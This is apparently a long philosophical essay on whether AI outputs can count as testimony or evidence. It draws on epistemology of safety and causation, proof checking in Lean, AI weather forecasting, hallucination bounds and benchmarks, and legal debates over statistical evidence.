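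Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, would keep the concept of testimony as it is. Most definitions require the speaker to have a communicative intention, which Bell presumes current AI systems lack. Some philosophers respond by revising the definitions or coining new terms, such as Freiman's "AI-testimony". Cummins (2026), in *Can Machines Testify?*, argues that requiring a human or human-like testifier was never necessary. Bell thinks revising the concept does little to answer practical questions, such as which of two disagreeing systems to rely on. Bell instead proposes reasoning about an AI system as if it were a human testifier, much as a physicist reasons about gas molecules as if they were billiard balls.

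Reasoning by analogy works only when the two things are alike in the relevant respect. Molecules resemble billiard balls in how they collide but not in having colours, so the comparison helps explain pressure but not colour. Someone can treat a chatbot as a witness without its having any particular link to the facts. But someone who does so to decide whether a bridge is closed needs the chatbot to be connected to the bridge, as a witness would be, and not just as fluent as a witness.

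Under Elizabeth Fricker's test, as DuVall (2026) explains it in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, a hearer should look for the best explanation of why the speaker said what they said, and trust the speaker only if, on that explanation, the speaker is sincere and competent. If a friend reports flying saucers, the best explanation may be that they are joking. Sincerity has no obvious counterpart in a model, but a driver can still ask whether the best explanation of the answer "closed" includes this morning's notice or only the many past closures. DuVall concludes that models can sometimes count as credible experts but not as credible testifiers of the ordinary kind.

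### Who vouches for the answer

Richard Moran defends the assurance view of testimony, on which a speaker who tells someone something takes responsibility for its truth. This gives the hearer a reason to believe it and a right to complain if it is false. Moran thinks that treating statements as evidence misses what is special about being told something. A footprint loses its value as evidence when a detective learns that somebody left it to make him believe something, whereas a speaker openly intends the hearer to believe what they say.

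Chatbots appear to vouch for their answers. *The Inconsistency Critique* points out that companies design them to apologise and correct themselves, and that users argue with them and get frustrated when they evade a question. But a chatbot's apology does not mean that anyone has accepted responsibility. Pritchard argues that some trust can be betrayed, and that an informant deserves this kind of trust only if they present what they believe to be true. Lackey's teacher fails this condition. A pupil who was raised as a creationist and gave up that belief because of her lessons might well feel betrayed on learning that she did not believe them herself, even though they were accurate.

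Other people may vouch for a model's words, but not necessarily for the ones the driver relies on. The road authority vouches for its own notice, not for a chatbot's paraphrase of it. A developer might vouch for a published error rate but not for the sentence "The bridge is closed today." A journalist who checks that sentence and publishes it under her own name does vouch for it, so her readers can rely on her word instead of the model's.

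Assurance does not require any link to the facts, since people can sincerely vouch for things they know nothing about. If a developer promised to pay for every wasted journey, the driver would have somebody to complain to, but the answer "closed" would be no better as evidence unless the promise led the developer to improve the system. People can also get evidence from a report without being given any assurance. Someone who overhears an engineer telling a colleague that the bridge is closed has about as much reason to believe it as the colleague. Defenders of the assurance view can reply that only the colleague was told, and only the colleague is entitled to complain. Assurance may therefore explain who is accountable for a report, but not why the report is likely to be true.

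### Reliable but unsafe

Two philosophers argue that AI often fails to give its users knowledge, and neither argument needs a premise about what speakers must contribute. In *AI as a pathway to knowledge?*, Pedersen (2025) argues that when a method relies on AI, its reliability and the truth of the resulting belief are not enough for knowledge, because the method must also not accept highly inaccurate AI outputs. A driver who would have believed the chatbot even if it had reported a bridge in the middle of the desert would presumably fail this requirement. The strange mistakes AI systems make also led Pedersen to argue later, from examples of altered images, that many true beliefs based on AI are unsafe.

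Pritchard applies the safety condition to generative AI as a whole. On Pritchard's view, a lottery player's belief that their ticket lost is unsafe if it rests on the odds alone, because a few balls falling differently would have made it false. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper could not so easily be wrong. Pritchard compares generative AI to a parachute that opens on 99% of jumps but has a design flaw that makes it very nearly fail every time. The parachute is statistically reliable, but Pritchard says nobody should trust it. Generative AI usually gives accurate answers, but it sometimes invents facts and even sources, and then readily withdraws them when a user objects. Pritchard takes this as a sign of "epistemic indifference", Johan Fredrikzon's phrase for a lack of concern with truth.

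The parachute example is less clear than it seems, because if two parachutes each failed on exactly 1% of jumps, a jumper would have no obvious reason to prefer the one without the near misses. Perhaps near misses worry us because they make us doubt that the rate will stay at 1%. "Generative AI" is also a very broad description of a method. A current model could hardly get the capital of France wrong, but it might easily invent the details of an obscure court case. If safety depends on how easily a particular belief could have been false, we have to judge the safety of each answer separately.

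Neither argument supports premise 1, because a causal link is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. The answer from the county's one working camera has a perfect causal link to the bridge but may be unsafe. The source that always answers "open" can be safe on a calm day, even though nothing about the bridge affects its answer.

Pritchard's conclusion also applies only to people whose only basis for a belief is the AI's answer. Those who check the answer against independent evidence can gain knowledge. How much a check adds depends on which errors it could reveal. For example, a driver who reads the road authority's notice after asking a chatbot would find out if the chatbot had invented a closure, but not if the authority had forgotten to take down an old notice.

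## Facts that cannot cause a report: mathematics and the future

A bridge closure can help cause a report of it, since the lowered barrier can appear in a camera image. On the usual view, numbers have no location and cause nothing, so the fact that 7 is prime never helped to produce a textbook that says so. Tomorrow's storm cannot help to produce this morning's forecast because it hasn't happened yet. If a report were evidence only of facts that helped to cause it, no proof would be evidence for a theorem and no forecast would be evidence of rain. Mathematics is the harder case because the fact that 7 is prime has no causes, while the storm has causes that it may share with the forecast.

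### Benacerraf's problem and Field's version

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf set out the difficulty about mathematics in 1973. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Benacerraf Problem of Mathematical Truth and Knowledge*, he wanted an account of mathematical truth to read mathematical sentences in the same way as other sentences, and to fit a reasonable theory of how people know things. Under the first requirement, "There is a prime number between 10 and 12" has the same form as "There is a bridge between the two villages", and it is true only if such a number exists. For the second, Benacerraf favoured a causal theory, on which Hermione knows that she is holding a black truffle because she sees it, and the truffle helps to cause what she sees. The number 11 has no such effect on anyone. If mathematical sentences mean what they seem to mean, it is unclear how anyone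 knows that they are true.

Benacerraf hoped for a better account and did not conclude that people know no mathematics. Most philosophers have blamed the causal theory instead. Goldman had restricted his version to empirical truths from the start, and David Lewis thought that mathematics refutes any causal theory meant to cover all knowledge. John Burgess and Gideon Rosen objected that causal theories also rule out knowledge of the future. This objection works only against theories that require the fact itself to be a cause, and Goldman's theory also allowed the fact and the belief to share a common cause.

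In 1989 Hartry Field restated the problem without relying on any theory of knowledge. He addressed platonists, who hold that mathematical objects exist outside space and time and independently of human minds. Platonists also think that the mathematical sentences most mathematicians accept are nearly always true. Field asks what explains this match, which can hardly be luck. Proof explains part of it, since mathematicians accept most theorems because somebody has proved them from axioms. But Field argues that platonists cannot explain, even in principle, why mathematicians accept true axioms.

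Clarke-Doane (2016), in *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?*, doubts that anyone has said clearly what such an explanation would have to show. If it has to show that mathematicians could not easily have gone wrong, platonists may have an answer, because evolution may have made some basic beliefs about quantity inevitable, and the truths could not have been different. It might instead have to show that mathematicians would have believed something else if mathematics had been different, but beliefs about ordinary objects don't meet that standard either. If atoms arranged like a car had somehow failed to make up a car, everyone would still have believed in cars.

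The right answer about axioms, whatever it is, affects human and machine mathematics equally, because both normally start from the same axioms. Someone who accepts theorems that people have proved already accepts whatever risk the axioms carry. When a machine reports a theorem, the new question is whether the theorem follows from the axioms.

### Changing the proof instead of the theorem

A driver can ask whether the answer about the bridge would have changed if the bridge had been open. The corresponding question about a theorem is hard to interpret. In *Anti-Luck Epistemologies and Necessary Truths*, Roland and Cogburn imagine a man, Sam, whose damaged calculator labels every number prime. Sam enters 131,071 and believes the result, which is correct only by luck.

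Sensitivity fails to rule out this luck. On the standard interpretation, it depends on what Sam would have believed in the most similar situations in which 131,071 is not prime. There are no such situations, so Sam's belief meets the condition automatically. The simple version of safety also fails to rule out the luck, because Sam is right in every situation in which he believes that 131,071 is prime.

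Some philosophers think that impossible suppositions can still be meaningful. Field points out that mathematicians can say what would follow if the axiom of choice, a standard axiom about sets, were false. But this helps little in working out what a calculator would display if 131,071 had a divisor other than 1 and itself. Arithmetic as a whole would have to be different, and no one knows what a circuit that works by arithmetic would then display.

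A better test keeps the fact fixed and varies the input. If Sam had entered 131,073, the calculator would have labelled that prime too, although it equals 3 × 43,691. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, and Pritchard after him, therefore ask whether the same method could easily have led to a false belief about something else. *Modal Security* (Clarke-Doane and Baras, 2019) includes this test in its definition of safety. Its example is a diner who works out tips by unreliable rules that happen to give the right answer for 20% of $9.98.

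Clarke-Doane describes a machine that labels sentences of logic as valid or invalid. Investigators have confirmed its earlier verdicts, and its last five are all "valid". Then a trusted source reveals that the machine was stuck when it produced those five. The five sentences may well be valid, and if they are, they could not have been invalid. Anyone using the machine should still stop relying on those five verdicts, because the stuck machine would have labeled an invalid sentence "valid" too.

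It is unclear which other inputs should count. Clarke-Doane and Baras admit that they have no helpful answer, and Zhao, in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*, argues that every existing proposal gives the wrong result in two cases, one of luck and one of knowledge. Roland and Cogburn raise a different objection. If a benevolent demon ensures that Sam's broken calculator shows only correct answers, the method could no longer easily mislead him, and they take this to defeat Williamson's repair. This objection seems weaker than the first, since the broken calculator and the demon together amount to a working calculator.

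For a written proof, what matters is whether the checking procedure would have accepted a faulty one, which anyone can test by giving it faulty proofs. This test also fits Dretske's theory, in which a signal carries information only about something that was not already certain. A theorem has an objective probability of 1, so strictly no signal carries the information that it is true. But a particular file may or may not contain a correct proof, and a verdict on the file can carry information about that.

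### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language in which people, and now AI models, write mathematics precisely enough for a program to check it. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, someone might write the numbers as 2k and 2m, and then rewrite their sum as 2(k + m). The checker accepts a proof only if each step follows, by a fixed rule, from the axioms, definitions or earlier results, so acceptance is very strong evidence that the theorem is true. Rejection is hardly evidence that a theorem is false, since the checker would reject this proof if its last line said 2km, and the theorem would still be true.

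The causal link that matters runs from the written proof to the verdict. If a bug made the checker report success without reading the file, or if it checked last week's version by mistake, its verdict would be no evidence for the new proof, even if that proof happened to be correct. An engineer can test this link by changing one symbol and running the checker again, much as an experimenter edits the notice about the bridge. How the proof was found matters far less. A proof that passes the check is equally good evidence whether a model found it through insight, a huge search or a lucky guess. This is also why developers can use a checker's verdicts to reward models in training.

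Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about what kind of knowledge a computer proof provides. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that no neighbouring regions share one. They used a program to check 1,834 cases, which was far more work than people could do by hand. Thomas Tymoczko concluded that our knowledge of the theorem was partly experimental, because it rested on the empirical claim that carefully written programs reliably give true results.

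Tyler Burge disagreed in 1998. He had already defended default trust in what other people say, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* describes his work on computer-aided proof as an extension of that view. Burge compares the computer with memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a lemma yesterday may rely on her memory without testing it first, unless she has some reason for doubt. Her ground for believing the lemma is still the proof, not a fact about her brain. Burge holds that people may likewise accept the program's printout without first gathering evidence that computers are reliable.

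Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, accept this for Appel and Haken, who could in principle have said what their program was doing at any moment. They deny it for language models, whose computations nobody can follow in that way. If a model merely states that a theorem is true, its good track record can give the reader only inductive support. But if the model also writes a proof, and a checker that people understand accepts it, Duede and Davey think the reader gains mathematical knowledge from the checker rather than the model, even if the proof is too long for any human to read.

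Burge's view remains disputed. *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori* objects that hearing or reading the words helps justify the hearer's belief and doesn't merely cause it. On the other side, *The epistemological status of computer-assisted proofs* (2008) argues that the possibility of bugs does not turn a computer-assisted proof into an experiment. This dispute matters less for judging a report than one might expect, because both sides can agree that a reader who learned that the computer had malfunctioned should stop relying on the result. On either view, then, the link from file to verdict must hold.

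### What the checker leaves open

Two AI results from 2026 show how much a checker can settle. The first concerns matrices, rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two n by n matrices by the obvious method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81, and by 2024 others had brought the exponent down to about 2.371. Many researchers expected the true limit to be 2. OpenAI's AI-generated proofs put it at exactly 9/4, or 2.25. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument and lists which parts people or programs had checked by the end of November.

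The faster method came in October, and human mathematicians soon proved it again. Shpilka's (2026) *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* is a human-written account. The proof that no method can do better followed on 24 November and works by contradiction. If some algorithm had an exponent below 9/4, it could be used to repeatedly compress certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. The networks would eventually be smaller than another theorem allows, so the algorithm cannot exist.

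OpenAI formalized the exponent in Lean and set up the statement for Comparator, which checks that a proof establishes exactly the stated theorem and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Otherwise, a proof could assume the theorem as an extra axiom. But neither program can check whether the formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose someone plausibly but wrongly defines a prime as a whole number above 1 that has no divisor greater than 1 and smaller than its square root. The number 9 satisfies this definition, so Lean would accept a proof that 9 is "prime". Only someone who knows what "prime" is supposed to mean could find the mistake.

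Maier read the formal statement of the matrix theorem and found that it differs slightly from the one in OpenAI's paper. The paper's theorem covers algorithms that use division, while the formal version allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication. This hardly affects the exponent, because Strassen showed in 1973 that removing divisions doesn't change it over infinite number systems, such as the real numbers. But the paper also gives a minimum of n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for each matrix size n, which is 500 million for n = 10,000. A reader who relies on that figure is relying on the paper's 111-page argument, not on Lean.

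In October OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers from the same collection after a sign error was found. Nobody had formalized them. A sign error is the sort of fault that makes a step fail in Lean, so the most useful thing to know about any particular result is whether it has been formalized, not how often OpenAI's mathematics is correct.

The second result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The equations "blow up" if they give a fluid infinite speed at some point, which, as Scientific American notes, is impossible in nature. In November Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, proved that the equations can blow up even without an outside force acting on the fluid, and supplied a Lean version of the proof. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao 2026) outlines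 the strategy. A computer first builds an approximate flow that repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales. A rigorous argument then turns the approximation into an exact solution.

Tao says the paper is technically readable but still needs a professionally written proof. According to the same post, Alpöge used an internal AI model to produce an enormous proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for how prime numbers are distributed. That proof exists only in Lean, so mathematicians can know that the hypothesis is true before any of them can explain why.

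Lean also cannot test the equations against real water or air. The blowup proof establishes something about the equations, but whether they describe a real fluid well enough for some purpose is an empirical question. In a September post, before the result, Tao (2026) wrote that a proof of blowup would not radically change how people model the weather. Forecasters already know from experience what their simulations can and cannot do.

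### Forecasts and their common causes

A weather forecast has the same causal structure as the falling barometer. Today's atmosphere causes both tomorrow's weather and the readings from weather stations, balloons and satellites. Forecasters combine these readings into an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, and a program uses it to calculate what will happen next. Traditional programs use the equations of physics, while AI weather models use patterns learned from decades of past weather. An AI model's weights give it an inherited link to how weather usually develops, and the latest readings give it a live link to the weather now. Without the readings, it could estimate little more than how often it rains at this time of year.

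Researchers can change the weather readings given to a model and see how its forecast changes, but they can't do the same with tomorrow's weather. They can also run the model on past days that were not in its training data and compare its forecasts with what happened. Google DeepMind did this with its model GenCast, in an evaluation published in *Nature* in 2025. The researchers trained GenCast on weather records up to 2018 and tested it on 2019, so the 2019 weather could not have influenced its weights. They compared its forecasts for up to 15 days ahead with those of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which ran the leading physics-based system. GenCast did better on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, altitude and time ahead.

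That figure counts wins, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was. It also doesn't show how far a driver should trust a forecast that gales will close the bridge on Friday. For that, the driver would need to know how often gales came when the model gave them the same probability. And no weather model can predict some kinds of closure, such as one caused by a lorry hitting the bridge on Friday, because today's readings contain no sign of the crash.

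The causal requirement still applies to these cases in a weaker form. Something that bears on whether the report is true must help cause the report, even if the reported fact itself does not. For a theorem this can be a written proof, and for a storm forecast it is the present state of the atmosphere. The process that produces the report must also usually give a different result when it starts from a faulty proof or from a calm day's readings.

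## Answers from a model's memory

A language model without web access will correctly give Albert Einstein's date of birth as 14 March 1879. His birth is one of the causes of that answer. A registrar in Ulm recorded the date, biographers repeated it, many web pages took it from the biographies, and developers trained the model on some of those pages.

The same kind of question can also produce an answer with no such history. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

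### From the fact to the answer

The causal link from a fact to a model's recalled answer runs through somebody's record of the fact, then the training text, the model's weights and the software's choice of words. It can break at any of these steps.

The written record may be false. Large collections of training text contain many factual errors, and Kalai and colleagues note that models repeat them, although post-training removes some common misconceptions. Copying an error strengthens the link between the record and the model's answer, but not the link between the fact and the record. If 500 websites copy a wrong date from one obituary, a model will probably learn that date well.

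A true record may also never reach the model, because nobody put it online or because the developers' filters removed it. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) shows how much factual recall depends on the training text by comparing small models trained on anonymised text with models trained on the ordinary version. On a test of factual recall called LAMA, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 40.3% when trained on the ordinary text and 3.8% when trained on the anonymised text. The facts and the original records were the same for both models, and only the training text differed.

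A model uses the same weights for everything in its training text, so records of similar things can blend. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's dissertation, they got three different titles, all suitable for a thesis on machine learning. None of the models gave the right title or year. Blending is a plausible explanation, though nobody traced these answers back to the training text. Reynolds predicts this kind of error, because training should preserve the general pattern of a body of records better than particulars such as quotations, identifiers and lists of authors. A reader would use those particulars to check the answer.

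Patterns in training data can sometimes be enough for a model to get facts right. In an experiment that Reynolds describes, researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves in the board game. The network developed an internal representation of the board, and its predictions changed when the researchers altered that representation. But the list of moves in an Othello game completely determines the position of the pieces, while a stranger's birthday can't be worked out from the rest of a training text.

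A record may be true when somebody writes it but out of date by the time the model answers. This can happen with the holder of an office or the state of the bridge, though not with a birthday. Finally, the software has to pick the words, and even if the weights give the right date a probability of 60%, random sampling will sometimes pick another.

### Inherited links and live links

Reynolds calls an output "answerable" to a fact if a mismatch between them can affect what the system produces or what people accept, and distinguishes two kinds of answerability. Derivative answerability is inherited from corrections that people made before the model's training ended. For example, if an astronomer fixes an error in a table of orbits and later books print the corrected figure, a model trained on those books benefits from the correction. Live answerability means that a new mismatch can still change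 the answer.

Reynolds holds that causal ancestry alone does not provide derivative answerability. Propaganda may leave traces in a model's weights as lasting as those of a scientific literature, but its writers revised it to please an audience or a party. The facts may even have helped cause the propaganda, as when a government loses a battle and announces a victory. A model that repeats the announcement has a causal link to the battle, but nobody corrected the announcement to match the result.

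A calibrated lead test has a live link to its sample, unlike a model that writes "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" because reports often contain such figures. Reynolds says that a system has corrective control over a claim only if it meets five conditions. A laboratory could meet them as follows:

- Target access: the amount of lead in the sample affects the instrument's reading.
- Detectability: the laboratory can notice a faulty reading by testing a reference sample whose lead content it knows.
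- Independence of the check: the reference value does not share the instrument's error.
- Attribution: the mismatch is specific enough to guide a response, for example by showing that the instrument reads 10% too high.
- Effective uptake: the laboratory can correct the figure in time.

The conditions must all hold along one connected path. Reynolds imagines a thermometer with a monitor that correctly raises an alert whenever the readings drift, but the staff ignore every alert. The staff are part of the system, so the system lacks effective uptake and therefore has no corrective control.

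A model with nothing but its weights fails the condition of target access, because changes in this sample cannot affect its answer. Even a perfect memory of ten thousand laboratory reports would not help. If the model correctly writes "3.2 mg", its answer matches the sample without depending on it, just as the reading on Dretske's thermometer matched the temperature of a room it was not in.

Some live links are temporary. A user who corrects a chatbot may change its answers for the rest of the conversation, but the weights stay the same and the next user starts from the old answer. When developers train a model against a program that checks arithmetic, mistakes change the weights, so the training process has corrective control over whatever the program checks. The model keeps the benefit of those corrections after training, but the program no longer checks its answers.

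A report can be evidence without corrective control. A printed encyclopedia cannot correct itself, but it is still good evidence of when Einstein was born.

### Facts that appear only once

Even a model trained on error-free text would get some facts wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove this for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. They build on *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which used a simpler setting without questions or the answer "I don't know".

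The result relates the error rate to the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training text. Although the model has seen those facts, their share also provides an estimate of how much remains unseen, using a method Alan Turing devised. For example, if a botanist records 100 plants in a meadow and 20 of them are each the only one of their species on the list, the chance that the next plant belongs to a new species is about 20%.

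In the same way, if 20% of the birthday statements in a training text appear only once, about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays are not in that text. A model that states birthdays as readily as its training text does will give dates for these people too, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

For a model trained on N examples, the bound is:

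error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, and E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any of the questions, which is 364 for birthdays. The term with N allows for chance in which facts the text includes. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces answers to which it gives a probability above 1/E and how often those answers occur in the kind of text it learned from.

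The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors and that there is only one way to state each fact. It also assumes that each correct answer is random and independent of the others, and that people's questions cover the same things in the same proportions as the training text. "I don't know" never counts as an error. Under these assumptions, the bound holds with at least 99% probability. Kalai and colleagues expect real training text, which contains errors, to produce more mistakes.

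Suppose the text has 100 million birthday statements, of which 20 million are singletons. Then s is 0.20, 2/E is about 0.005, and the term with N is about 0.015. If δ is zero, the model gives wrong answers at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20% in this case, so the bound is close to the best possible.

With a million statements and the same singleton rate, the guaranteed minimum falls below 8%. With 10,000, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. According to *Innovation* (2026), the 2023 version needs a further assumption to guarantee anything once the training text is large enough relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it.

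The bound allows a model to make no errors if δ is large enough. For example, a model that states every birthday in its training text and otherwise answers "I don't know" would never be wrong. It would give a high probability to everything it says, but about 20% of the statements in fresh text would be birthdays to which it gives no probability. So δ would be about 0.20, which cancels the singleton rate.

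Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions. They conclude that such errors are inevitable only for base models. Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer, but most tests of progress reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose stating a penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

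### How often current models answer wrongly

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests their memory with difficult factual questions. In November 2025, it asked 6,000 questions on 42 topics, and even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The company has since removed questions that had become too easy. On the newer set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads, answering 79% of the questions correctly at its highest setting. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it answers about 12% wrongly and declines or only partly answers about 9%.

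The company's "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. It is the share of these that the model answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. Fable 5.2's scores imply a rate of more than 50%. Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest rate, at 4%.

A low rate makes the answers a model gives more trustworthy, but it doesn't show that the model knows much, since one that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Suppose a model with a rate of 4% knew the answers to half the questions. It would give 50 right answers and 2 wrong ones per 100 questions, so about 96% of its answers would be right. The figure for Fable 5.2 is about 87%, leaving partial answers aside, although it would answer many more questions correctly than the hypothetical model.

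More accurate models don't always hallucinate less. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 was right more often than Claude Fable 5 (67.2% against 65.4%) but also had a higher hallucination rate (72.6% against 63.6%). Eight days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a much lower hallucination rate than GPT-5.6 Sol (51% against 92%) and was no less accurate.

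Other tests show similar differences between models. *Jais 3* (2026) reports that two of three leading models guessed almost every time they lacked the answer to a question in SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. The Jais 3 models, built mainly for Arabic, usually declined to answer in those cases.

Models may also answer when there is no fact to recall. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested six older open models on concepts that do not exist. The models gave false answers 33.4% of the time when asked what a concept meant, but only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. Models that more often declined to answer about invented concepts also tended to decline more often about real ones, so some of their success came from general caution.

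These results qualify a claim that Reynolds makes about invented answers. Hicks and colleagues argued in 2024 that systems like ChatGPT produce their outputs with indifference to truth. Reynolds instead blames the lack of a route from the facts to the answer, and says the remedy is to supply one rather than to improve the model's attitude. But teaching a model to decline when it would otherwise guess makes its remaining answers better evidence, even though it adds no route to the facts.

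### Referring to someone without tracking the facts

DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July as Kalai's birthday, and most people would call that answer false. This suggests that the answer was about Kalai, because otherwise it would not have got anyone's birthday wrong. Yet his actual birthday seems to have had no influence on the date the model gave.

On one influential view, a name refers to a person because of the history of its use. Parents name a child, other people learn the name from them, and later speakers use it for the same person. This would explain how people can talk about Aristotle, whom nobody alive has met. As Reynolds reports, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a language model's words can also refer to things because of the history of those words. They imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory-deprivation chamber and learns about the world only through a text screen.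 On their view, his words can still refer to things outside the chamber.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a similar case to argue the opposite. In their example, an octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands, learns to predict the messages well, and then tries to impersonate one of the two people sending them. Bender and Koller think its messages have no connection to what the islanders are talking about.

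Reynolds observes that Izzy and the octopus have the same limitation, whichever view of reference is correct. Suppose a storm destroys a hut on one of the islands and no message mentions the damage. If someone asks about the hut, the octopus may still describe it as standing. The octopus's phrase "the hut" may refer to the hut, but its answer does not track what happened to the hut.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models' outputs have meaning, but they accept that a speaker can use the name "Aristotle" competently without any causal contact with him. They also allow that a person can borrow a meaning from someone else. Suppose Sita overhears "A bat is stuck in the window" without knowing which kind of bat the speaker has in mind. If she reports that someone said so, her words mean whatever the original speaker intended, so her report could have a meaning she doesn't know. Hattiangadi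 and Schoubye think such cases are rare, and that an intention still settles the meaning. The report's value as evidence about the window depends on whether the original speaker had reason to know what was there.

The dispute about reference does not affect whether the two birthday answers are evidence. "3 July" is a false statement about Kalai if the model's words refer, and otherwise a string of characters that may give a reader a false belief about him. On both views, the model's answer about Einstein is evidence because it depends on records of his birth.

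### When recall is evidence

If Einstein had been born a day later, the registrar and the biographers would have written 15 March, and the model would very probably have given that date. DeepSeek-V3 would presumably have made the same guesses about Kalai even if he had been born a day later. A recalled answer is evidence about a fact when the records depended on that fact and influenced the weights strongly enough to affect the answer. If the fact can change, the answer is evidence mainly of how things stood when people made the records. The driver at the bridge therefore needs a live link, but one would add almost nothing to the answer about Einstein, whose date of birth can no longer change.

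Readers usually can't see whether an answer depends on a record. Suppose a model states 100 birthdays, 80 from records it has learned correctly and 20 by guessing. A reader who knows only this should be about 80% confident in each date, based on the model's general reliability with birthdays. If the reader then learns that a particular date is a guess, that confidence should fall to about 1 in 365, because birthdays are spread almost evenly over the year.

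Asking again in a new conversation can expose a guess, as it did with Kalai's birthday. But if the model repeats its answer, this shows only that its weights make that answer likely. A wrong date that 500 websites had copied would pass the same test. Reynolds therefore distinguishes agreement among a model's own answers from an external check.

A model's habit of declining can also help the reader. If the model nearly always declines when it has learned no record of a fact, an answer is a sign that such a record exists, though the record might be false or out of date. If the model answers every question, the reader has to look elsewhere even to find out whether there was a record.

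## Statistical guesses and evidence about the particular case

A reader who knows only that a model gets 80% of birthdays right can be about 80% confident in each date it gives. Courts have long been reluctant to base verdicts on this kind of statistic alone. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) describes two versions of a case in which a bus causes harm. In one, an eyewitness whose identifications are right roughly 70% of the time recognises it as a Blue Bus Company bus. In the other, nobody saw whose bus it was, but Blue Bus runs 70% of the buses in town.

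A civil claim normally succeeds if it is more likely than not to be true, and both kinds of evidence seem to make it 70% likely that the bus was Blue's. Yet courts readily accept the eyewitness's testimony and usually refuse to rely on the company's share of the buses. Psychologists have found that other people share this reluctance, which the philosopher Lewis Ross says is known as the Wells effect.

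The two probabilities are equal only if Blue and its rival were equally likely to be responsible before the eyewitness testified. If Blue ran just 10% of the buses, her testimony would raise the probability that Blue was responsible to only about 21%. If the companies were the same size, her testimony would raise it to 70%, but most people would still rather rely on her than on a company's 70% share of the buses in another town.

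### Thomson's causal explanation

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, uses a similar case. A taxi forces Mrs Smith to swerve into a parked car, and she breaks both legs. She cannot see the taxi's colour, but Red Cab operates six out of ten cabs in town that night. Thomson suspects that people want evidence with an appropriate causal connection to Red Cab's having caused the accident, and Red Cab's share of the cabs has no such connection.

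If the cab looked red to a witness, the testimony would have a causal link to the cab's color, because the cab's being red would explain why it looked red. Evidence can also concern a cause of the accident, such as a drunken party that Red Cab gave for its drivers that evening. Or the evidence and the accident can share a cause. If a red cab with a drunk driver hit a parked car four blocks further on, the driver's drunkenness would explain both crashes.

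Thomson can accept statistical evidence when it is causally connected with the fact at issue. If an employer's workforce differs sharply in racial composition from the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both that difference and the employer's refusal to hire a particular applicant, which would causally connect the statistics with the refusal. Non-statistical evidence can also lack such a connection. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, the 1945 case behind this debate, the plaintiff showed that the defendant had the only franchise for a bus line on the street where a bus harmed her. The court said that at most the "mathematical chances" somewhat favoured her claim.

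Thomson accepts that an eyewitness may be less reliable than a statistic, so she bases her preference for the eyewitness on what knowledge requires. For example, Bert holds five of the hundred tickets in a lottery, and Alfred concludes that Bert will lose. Bert does lose, but Alfred didn't know he would, because it was just luck that Bert's tickets lost. Alice knows that a ticket seller tore up Bertha's stub before the draw. This guarantees that Bertha will lose, so it is much more plausible that Alice knows the outcome.

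A jury that decides by tossing a coin acts unjustly even if the defendant is guilty. Thomson thinks the same may be true of a jury that relies on bare statistics. In one of her examples, Tice fires 95 pellets at a man and Simonson independently fires five. A single pellet kills him, and nobody can tell whose it was. In a survey Thomson cites, more than two thirds of judges put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at 95% or less, yet most people would hesitate to convict Tice of murder. If a jury did convict him and the verdict were true, the jury would have been right only by luck.

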